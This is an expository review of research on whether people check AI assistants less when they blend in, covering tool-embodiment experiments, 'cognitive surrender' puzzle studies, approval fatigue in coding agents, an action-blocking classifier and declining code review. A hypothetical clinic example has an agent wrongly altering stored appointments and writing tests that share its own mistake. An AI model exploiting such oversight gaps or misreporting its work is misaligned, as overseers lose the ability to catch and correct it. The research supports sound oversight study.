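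| Inline text suggestions | Suggestions appear in the user's own draft, so there is little separate interface to notice | Visible until she accepts the words, then often lost unless the program marks them | Easy to overlook, because she is already thinking about the next sentence and the words seem to be hers |
| Search summaries | The summary sits on a results page she has used for years | A label may identify it, but a hurried reader could take it for a quotation from a website | Links make checking easy, but she may feel that she already has her answer |
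| Wearables | A display or voice may fade from notice after long use | Clear when she has asked a question, less so when information appears unasked among the things she sees and hears | She may be walking or talking to someone, with little chance to stop |

The last column matters most for scrutiny. A user who forgets that AI helped write an email may still be careful because she knows her boss will read it. But if it never occurs to her that a date in the email might be wrong, she won't check it against her calendar, even if the assistant's name is printed beside every word it wrote.

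## Whether people check less when an assistant works smoothly

No published study seems to have measured both how much people notice an AI assistant and how much they check it. Researchers would need both measurements to find out whether people check an assistant less once they stop noticing it. They have measured how much people notice computer mice and virtual tongs while using them, and how much people check automated aids and chatbots. There is good evidence that people often accept wrong answers from AI, but it doesn't show whether they do so because they have stopped noticing the assistant.

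### A mouse that stops obeying

Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, tested Heidegger's account of the broken tool with a computer mouse. Participants played a game like herding a sheep. A blue dot kept moving away from the player's pointer, and the player had to keep the dot near the centre of a pen while counting backwards aloud in threes. About halfway through each one-minute trial, the pointer began to jump around the spot where it should have been, then worked normally again a few seconds later.

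The researchers wanted the mouse to become unready-to-hand in Heidegger's sense, so they made the fault troublesome but not bad enough to end the game.

In the first experiment, with six students, the researchers tracked a marker on the player's hand and analysed the small fluctuations in its acceleration. In white noise, each fluctuation is unrelated to earlier ones. In pink noise, also called 1/f noise, it is weakly related even to fluctuations from much earlier. To tell the two apart, the researchers took a running total of the measurements and cut it into blocks of length n. They fitted a straight line to each block, calculated the typical distance F(n) between the line and the data, and repeated this for other block lengths. F(n) grows in proportion to n^α, where α is 0.5 for white noise and 1 for ideal pink noise.

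Some psychologists take pink noise as a sign that the parts of a system continually change one another's behaviour, instead of each doing a fixed job. Dotov and colleagues found that α was above 0.5 while the mouse worked, and concluded that the player and the mouse formed a single system. During the fault, α fell towards 0.5 but stayed slightly above it.

The second experiment has more to do with noticing. The researchers reasoned that attention is limited, so a player attending to the mouse would have less left for arithmetic. The analysis covered nine of the thirteen participants, because two lost control of the dot and two forgot to resume counting after the fault. The nine counted more slowly during the fault and recovered afterwards. Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, describe the average counting rate during the fault as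 close to zero.

These results fit Heidegger's account, but they don't show that the players were attending to the mouse. The fault also made the game harder, so the players may have stopped counting to concentrate on the dot. Dotov and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked attention only indirectly and that other explanations are possible.

The analysis of hand movements is also open to doubt. Other researchers have shown that systems whose parts do fixed jobs can produce pink noise too. Nie and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data with a method they consider more reliable, which measures how widely the scaling varies within a recording. They expected this spread to narrow when the fault disrupted the system. It fell from 0.236 before the fault to 0.202 during it, but was still 0.199 afterwards, when the mouse was working again. They hadn't predicted this, and suggest that the fault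 had been taxing. If a wider spread meant that players noticed the mouse less, this result would mean they were still noticing it after it was working again.

*Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* has a similar difficulty. It reports pink noise in people's arm movements as they explored openings with a rod and with a device called the Enactive Torch. The pattern was the same in early and late trials, which the researchers take as a sign that people readily incorporate such tools. But Polanyi's stick user stops noticing the stick only with practice, so if the pattern is there from the start, it probably doesn't measure that change.

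### Measuring where attention goes

*Quantitative Measurement of Tool Embodiment for Virtual Reality Input Alternatives* (Alzayat, Hancock and Nacenta, 2019) measured more directly whether people attended to the tool or to the task. Sixty participants in virtual-reality headsets used virtual tongs to pick up lettered cubes and spell words. Some worked the tongs with a real grabbing tool, some with a standard controller and some with their finger and thumb. While they worked, one of the dots on the cubes and tongs changed colour every two seconds, and participants pressed a button whenever they noticed.

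Each five-minute trial had 90 changes on the cubes and 60 on the tongs. If D_task and D_tool are the shares of these that a participant noticed, her score is:

(D_task − D_tool) / (D_task + D_tool)

The score runs from −1, when a person notices changes only on the tongs, to +1, when she notices them only on the cubes. If she notices 45 of the 90 changes on the cubes and 6 of the 60 on the tongs, her rates are 0.5 and 0.1, and her score is about 0.67.

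In half the trials, the tongs sometimes failed to grip a cube or dropped it. The average score was 0.65 in trials with working tongs and 0.46 in trials with faulty ones. So the tongs drew some attention when they were faulty, but participants still noticed a larger share of the changes on the cubes than on the tongs.

The score also differed by how people worked the tongs, at 0.67 with the hand and 0.44 with the controller, although the two groups completed similar numbers of words. People can therefore do about equally well with two tools while giving them different amounts of attention. This is useful for testing AI assistants, because a researcher would want to change how noticeable an assistant is without changing how well it works.

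The average score fell from 0.61 in the first half of the experiment to 0.50 in the second, although participants became faster. If people notice a tool less with practice, the score should have risen. Perhaps participants had learned to watch tongs that sometimes failed, or had got better at looking for the dots on them. Asking people to watch for dots on a tool encourages them to look at it, so the score can't measure how much they would have noticed the tool without that instruction.

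*Tool Extension in Human-Computer Interaction* (2019) describes another measure, based on how quickly people respond when a touch on the hand and a visual signal on the tool match or conflict. The measure showed an effect for both a mouse and a touchpad, compared with using no tool. It seems best suited to tools that people move by hand. It is hard to see what it would compare for a program that finishes sentences.

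The dot method would be easier to adapt, but it needs a tool that the experimenter can make fail at will. The experimenter could easily make a writing assistant freeze or put its words in the wrong place, and the user would notice at once. But the failures that matter most here, like the wrong date, don't interrupt her. A study of AI assistants would have to use obvious failures to measure noticing and hidden ones to measure checking.

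### What older automation showed

Psychologists were studying how people check machines well before chatbots existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automated systems and decision aids. It brought together automation bias and complacency, two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should.

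They found that complacency occurs when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They also found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

This gives a different explanation of why the email writer misses the wrong date. She may be aware of the assistant but too busy with her next paragraph to check what it wrote. If so, giving her fewer things to do, or a separate time for checking, might help more than making the assistant more noticeable.

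Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish between an aid giving wrong advice and an aid giving none when it should. They studied what happened the first time an aid failed, after people had repeatedly seen it work correctly. An AI assistant can fail in either way. It might put the wrong date in an email, or leave the penalty clause out of a contract summary. The missing clause is probably harder to catch, because the reader sees nothing to doubt.

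When an assistant is highly reliable, checking everything it does may not be sensible. Suppose an assistant that helps someone write emails gets one date in 200 wrong, and checking a date against a calendar takes 20 seconds. The writer would then spend over an hour on checks for each error she found. That is a poor use of her time if the emails are about lunch, but not if they are about court deadlines. So a low rate of checking doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Failing to catch errors that are common, serious or easy to find is more worrying.

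### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

The most detailed recent evidence comes from three experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

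Participants solved seven puzzles. Some participants could consult a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without an assistant and 238 had one. Those with the assistant opened the chat for slightly more than half the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong.

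The second figure overstates the harm the assistant did. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed wrong advice would probably have made the same mistake anyway. Overall accuracy shows the harm more clearly. It was 31.5 per cent when the assistant was wrong, about 14 points lower than without an assistant, and 71 per cent when the assistant was right. The assistant was wrong about half the time, so these figures average roughly 51 per cent, slightly better than people did alone.

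But their confidence rose by more than that. Participants with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Confidence wasn't reliably lower among participants who had received more wrong answers.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a single puzzle without the assistant, 32.6 per cent of them answered correctly, compared with 46.9 per cent of those with unlimited time. But people followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). Presumably most people with unlimited time didn't use it to check the assistant.

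The third experiment tested whether 450 people would check more if they had a reason to. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often than the control group, so they hadn't just become suspicious of all the assistant's advice.

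The table shows how accuracy changed in the first and third experiments. The figures for the assistant include puzzles where participants chose not to consult it.

| Experiment and group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

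Rewards and feedback helped in all three situations, but the assistant still did a lot of damage when it was wrong. The same group received both, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Besides motivating people, the feedback showed those who had followed the assistant into an error that it made mistakes.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across all the experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave count every case of following the wrong answer as surrender. But that would include someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and found that the assistant agreed with her,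 even though she did try to check.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of doing so. However, participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so relying on the assistant may have affected their answers.

Participants weren't foolish to follow the assistant. They couldn't see the instructions that made it fail, and most of them probably had reason to expect a well-known chatbot to solve short puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

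### At work and in the user's own draft

Two other lines of research come closer to the email writer's situation. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed people who use AI in office work and similar jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Unlike the puzzles, the survey covers real work, but it relies on what people remember and are willing to say, and a person who never thought of checking a date is unlikely to remember that she didn't. It also can't show whether confidence in AI makes people think less critically or whether something else, such as an easy task, explains both.

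In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions, shown as they wrote, favoured one side. Participants moved towards that side, both in their text and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on other political and social questions. Participants were mostly unaware that the assistant had influenced them.

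These experiments show that an assistant can affect people without their noticing the effect, which is one of the things Wheeler feared. But participants could see the suggestions and knew that a program was producing them. They missed the slant, or its influence on their own views. Keeping every suggested word in bright red might not have helped them notice it.

An opinion is also harder to check than a date. The writer can look up when her meeting is, but she can't look up what she would have thought about social media if she had written the paragraph alone.

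### Not looking and not being able to tell

People can miss an error because they don't look for it, or because they look but can't recognise it. Studies that count how often people follow wrong advice usually don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters because a reminder to check helps only people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

The third puzzle experiment gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. Without the assistant, people got 42.4 per cent of the answers right under ordinary conditions and 64.2 per cent with rewards and feedback. So more effort or a warning about tricky puzzles could have prevented errors in about a fifth of the answers. More than a third were still wrong with rewards and feedback, and some of the people who gave those answers would probably have accepted the assistant's mistake however carefully they considered it.

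But checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Someone who can't solve the bat-and-ball puzzle may still be able to add up the assistant's answer and see that it comes to $1.20. A person who couldn't summarise a contract well might be able to compare one sentence of a summary with the clause it describes. The 64.2 per cent probably underestimates how many people could have caught a wrong answer if they had known how to test it.

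The experiments gave mixed results on whether intelligence protects people from an assistant's mistakes. In the first, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow wrong advice. In the second, participants' scores did not predict whether they followed the assistant, but their trust in AI did. When Shaw and Nave combined all the experiments, people with higher scores were somewhat less affected by whether the assistant was right or wrong.

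Using AI may also make people less able to check it. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. The research suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during these examinations can become worse at making diagnoses without it. A doctor whose skill has declined might look carefully at the screen and still fail to see what the AI missed.

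Patients may still be better off when doctors use such systems, even if the doctors lose some skill, if the AI finds enough problems that the doctors would have overlooked. But hospitals that rely on these doctors to catch the AI's mistakes can't assume that the doctors will stay as good at it as they were when the system arrived. The hospitals would need to test the doctors without the AI from time to time.

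People who start using AI early may never learn how to check its work. A trainee who has always read summaries of contracts may not know which clauses usually cause trouble, so she has little reason to notice when a summary omits one. Because she hasn't read whole contracts, she hasn't learned what to look for and can't check the summaries.

The email writer, by contrast, could see that the date in her email was wrong if she looked. If making an assistant more noticeable helps at all, it should help with errors like this one.

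### The experiment that is missing

A smooth assistant usually differs from a clumsy one in several ways. It tends to be more accurate, so people have good reason to trust it. It is quicker to use, so stopping to check seems to take longer. It may also write more fluently. If people check a smooth assistant less, any of these differences could be the reason, whether or not they have stopped noticing it.

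Shaw and Nave think fluent, confident answers make people less likely to scrutinise them. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the answers' fluency, and they list it among the factors that may change the effect.

The participants almost certainly noticed the assistant, since they had to open a chat and ask it a question. They still followed most of its wrong answers, so noticing an assistant isn't enough to make people check it well. Noticing the assistant could still have helped, since nobody knows how the same people would have done with one they had stopped noticing.

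To find out, researchers would have to vary how noticeable an assistant is and keep everything else the same. They could ask office workers to answer realistic emails over several weeks, long enough to get used to the assistant. Everyone would get the same suggestions at the same speed, including the same few wrong dates, and could check dates in the same calendar with one click. Accepted words would immediately look like the rest of the draft for one group and stay in a different colour for another.

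The colour might make people check more because they take it as a warning that the words are unreliable, rather than because it helps them notice the assistant. The researchers could tell everyone at the start how often the assistant makes mistakes, and explain that the colour shows only where words came from. They could also add a third group that sees no colour but gets an occasional written reminder about the mistakes. If that group did as well as the one with coloured words, occasional reminders would be enough, and the assistant wouldn't need to stay noticeable.

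The researchers would also have to confirm that the colour worked. They could occasionally hide the draft and ask participants which sentences the assistant had supplied, or adapt the dots that Alzayat and colleagues used, placing some beside the suggestions and some elsewhere on the page. Both methods draw attention to the assistant, so it would be best to use them with participants outside the main comparison.

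For each wrong date, the program would record whether the person opened the calendar, which shows that she looked, and whether she corrected the email, which shows that she found the error. At the end, the researchers would show her any sentence whose error she had missed, next to the right calendar entry, and ask whether the two agreed. If she now saw the mistake, she had been able to recognise it all along.

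Such an experiment would be affordable. Suppose 20 per cent of people catch a wrong date when the assistant's words blend in, and 30 per cent do when those words stay coloured. If each person saw one wrong date, about 290 people in each group would give the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need somewhat fewer people if each person saw several wrong dates, and many more if the effect were smaller.

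If people with coloured words noticed the assistant more and caught more errors, that would be the first direct evidence that an assistant is harder to check when it goes unnoticed. If they noticed it more but caught no more errors, trust, workload or the effort of checking would more likely explain the errors they missed. They might also catch fewer errors. Polanyi thought people perform worse when they attend to their tools, and a writer who keeps looking at the coloured words may pay less attention to what her sentences say.

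## Checking an assistant that acts by itself

Colouring an assistant's words helps only if the user sees them before they have any effect. The email writer can see them in time, because nothing leaves her computer until she presses send. If she let an agent answer her mail, it could send a client the wrong date while she was at lunch.

Someone who uses an agent sees less of the work than someone who accepts suggestions in a draft. She mainly sees requests for approval, short progress notes, and the finished work. Most of the evidence on how people check agents comes from programming, where agents are already common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, in which 31 per cent of developers said they used AI agents in 2025, and 59 per cent said so in a smaller survey in April 2026.

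### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains the booking system for a clinic in New York, and the system's reminder emails give the wrong day for some evening appointments. The system stores appointments in London time, and 8 p.m. on Tuesday in New York is already Wednesday in London. She asks a coding agent to fix the emails.

When she writes the request, she can also set limits, such as which files the agent may read and which commands need her approval. If she wants the wording of the emails left alone, this is the easiest time to say so.

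The agent then shows her its plan, which is to convert the times before writing each email and to correct the appointments already in the database. The second step is a mistake because the stored times are right. If she reads that step, she can remove it with a one-sentence reply.

Next, the agent proposes changes to some files. She sees which lines it would remove and add, and she can reject the changes. She can also undo them later, because programmers keep old versions of their code.

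Mistakes are harder to undo when the agent runs commands. Suppose it asks to run a script that updates patients' stored appointments, and the user sees one line of text with the script's name. If she approves, the script changes hundreds of real appointments within seconds. She may be able to restore last night's backup, but she would lose the bookings made since. If the script also emails patients about their new times, she can't take those messages back.

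The agent then runs its tests, small programs that check whether the software gives the expected results, and reports that they all passed. She can read the tests or add her own. But if the agent wrote its tests with the same mistaken assumption about the stored times, passing them shows only that the code matches that assumption.

Finally, the new code arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared program. She or a colleague can read it, ask for changes or reject it. The pull request shows the changed code but not the changed appointments, so even a careful reviewer may miss the most serious damage.

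Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

### How people answer approval requests

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before changing any file or running any command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this was a safe default, but it meant users couldn't give the agent a large task and walk away. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

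Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who judges every request perfectly will still approve 99.9 per cent of them, only slightly fewer than someone who approves them all unread.

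Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, it planted a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, though testers who got through 50 requests may also have been hastier to begin with.

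Many users stop some or all approval requests from appearing. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests.

Anthropic measured its own product and published these figures to justify changing it. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those it classes as risky. This program blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, though in August it still advised people to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high.

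If those results hold outside the test, most users are safer in auto mode, but they lose a chance to notice what the agent is doing. The clinic's developer would not be asked about the script. The second program might let it run because she had approved a plan that included it, so reading the plan would matter even more.

In a survey independent of the company, Wu and colleagues found that 64 per cent of 203 developers using various agents said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or outside services. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers kept these 203 submissions after screening 583.

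Developers who knew about the risks tended to be less careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Some difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Approving more and interrupting more

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

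Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The higher rate among experienced users suggests that people had not stopped supervising when they used automatic approval.

So people can pay less attention to individual actions and still correct the work, much as a carpenter watches the nail and not the hammer. The clinic's developer can notice that the agent is changing the wording of the emails without reading every file-search command. She can then stop it and tell it to leave the wording alone.

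People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions were unrelated to errors, such as when people already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic used Claude to sort these reasons, so the percentages depend partly on how it classified them.

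Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. These questions help a user who isn't watching, but an agent may not ask if it has misunderstood the task and shows no sign of doubt.

Several things weaken the evidence from interruptions. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, while someone who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt, so the interruptions may partly replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it. Experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run without interrupting, and the figures don't show whether they were watching during those turns. The news site The Decoder read the same data as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

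Interrupting also works better for some errors than for others. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a poor approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. An attentive user may have several minutes to stop an agent that has misunderstood the task. But the script that changes the appointments finishes before she can react, so she has to catch it in the plan or the approval request.

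### Who reads the finished work

When people check fewer steps along the way, more depends on the review at the end. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and the AI use of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

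To estimate the effect of AI on output, the researchers compared each developer's pull requests before and after the developer started using it. They then compared this change with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For review, they tracked the company's totals over time, which is weaker evidence about causes.

By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The table shows how review changed.

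| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a person's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a person's approval, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that she didn't read the code, since a good change may need no comment. But this pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had no more time than before.

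Reviewers at this company don't seem to have checked code less carefully because AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more comments, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through automated review and approval, so some of the decline in human review was the company's decision rather than a lapse by reviewers.

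The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may not have reached this point.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, 61 per cent received no review. Many pull requests by people go unreviewed too. In projects that had both kinds, 29 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 35 per cent of the people's received no review. Their counts for those projects imply that a person helped review about 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the people's.

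The larger difference was in how people took part in reviews. Among reviewed pull requests, people did the review without any AI for 8 per cent of those by agents and 25 per cent of those by people. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2 per cent of those on people's work. Somebody may give such an instruction after reading the code closely or after seeing only that a test had failed.

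Other studies suggest that people who do review AI code review it seriously. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners. Most trusted AI-written pull requests less at first than those written by people, but described checking both in much the same ways. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code. Even so, the amount of code that nobody reads could still be growing.

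Some developers have agents do much of the reviewing and then look at the result themselves. One of them says in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) that "agents and humans catch different types of errors." If that is right, more automated review can't fully make up for less human review.

### Unread requests or attention moved elsewhere

People who approve nearly every request may have stopped reading them because they come so often, or they may have sensibly decided to spend their attention on plans and results instead. Most testers approved planted commands they should have refused, which supports the first explanation, but the rejected plans and the interruptions support the second. Both could be true of the same developer, who might read plans closely and approve commands by habit.

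The survey by Wu and colleagues found little sign that people who are less careful in one way make up for it by being more careful in another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't report using more safeguards either. However, some people are careful about everything, and such differences between people could hide a trade-off that each person makes.

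Checking results instead of steps also makes sense only if the results show the errors and somebody has time to look. The clinic's developer can find a badly converted date in the new code, but she won't find the altered appointments there. As for time, 69 per cent of the developers in the survey agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. On present evidence, people often leave single requests unread. This does little harm when they can still see and undo the consequences, but it is much riskier when the action is quick, permanent and invisible in the finished work.

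To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to observe the same developers both when they approve the assistant's actions and when they review its finished code. With the developers' consent, researchers could plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command among the approval requests and a fault in the finished code, in projects the developers care about. Developers who had moved their attention to results would often miss the command but find the fault at least as often as colleagues who checked every step. Those who had stopped reading would tend to miss both.

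Records that companies may already hold could also help distinguish developers who read selectively from those who approve by habit. A selective reader should take longer to approve a command that deletes files than one that lists them, while someone approving by habit would take about as long over each. The records could also show whether the people who approve automatically are the same ones who interrupt, and whether they interrupt before the agent does something they can't undo.

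## Ways of making an assistant noticeable when it matters

If an assistant asks for attention all the time, users may stop giving it, as many Claude Code users seem to have done with approval requests. Designers have therefore looked for ways to make people check when an answer is likely to be wrong or a mistake would be serious. Researchers have tested several since 2021. Some make people less likely to follow wrong answers, but most take time, and some also make people less willing to follow right ones.

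### Deciding before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such features with 199 participants, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, but it gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. With one feature, people chose first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. With another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and with the third, they had to click a button to see it. For comparison, some people saw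 the advice and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

When people saw wrong advice immediately, they picked the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people without any AI. The forcing features raised the 8 per cent to 27 per cent, which closed less than half of the gap.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference: people were correct 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it. Since forcing helped when the advice was wrong, it probably made people slightly worse when the advice was right. People rated the systems with forcing features as more complex. None of the three features clearly beat the others, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

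The benefit was also uneven. Among people who said they enjoy thinking hard, the forcing features cut the share who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the others, the share fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be due to chance. The first group was also the one that liked the forcing features less than immediate advice.

Users who have to decide before seeing the assistant's answer may end up doing the work it was supposed to save them. Someone who wants a contract summarized, for example, would first have to read the contract. Deciding first makes more sense for a doctor who can form an opinion of a scan quickly and needs to keep her skill at reading scans.

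People who answer a question before seeing an assistant's advice may still not know when to change their answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues (2024) had 397 people answer logic questions from an American law school admission test, then see advice from GPT-4o and answer again. The advice was right about half the time. Accuracy rose from 36 to 46 per cent, but it would have reached 62 per cent if people had finished with the right answer whenever their first answer or the advice was right.

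Another approach is to ask people questions about the AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

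In the clinic example, a question about assumptions might prompt the developer to check whether the stored appointment times are really wrong, which would reveal the agent's mistake. But GPT-4o wrote these questions in this study, and a model that has misunderstood a task may not list the assumption that matters.

The study by Ghosh and colleagues gives little reason to think that either the questions about assumptions or the "what if" questions help. The researchers report in their abstract that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who got these questions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who got the "what if" questions, but they were not significantly better than people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who got questions about assumptions judged the drafts less accurately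 than those who got none. People found the "what if" questions more helpful, which suggests that designers can't rely on users' opinions to choose between such features.

Forcing could backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some researchers have found forcing may make automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors.

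### Explanations and links to sources

Giving people something to check the answer against would be less of a burden. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in an earlier test got right. An imaginary assistant called Theta got half of the questions wrong. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither.

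| Theta's answer came with | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Average time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 minutes |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 minutes |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 minutes |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 minutes |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. They were fluent paragraphs that argued for Theta's answer, even when it was wrong. Links made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, links also added about half a minute per question.

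People who got links without an explanation were best at resisting wrong answers, but the figures in the table imply that adding an explanation to the links improves overall accuracy if the assistant is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If the assistant were right 95 per cent of the time, people would get about 77 per cent of the questions right with both and 71 per cent with links alone. This assumes that they would treat a more reliable assistant the same way, which nobody tested.

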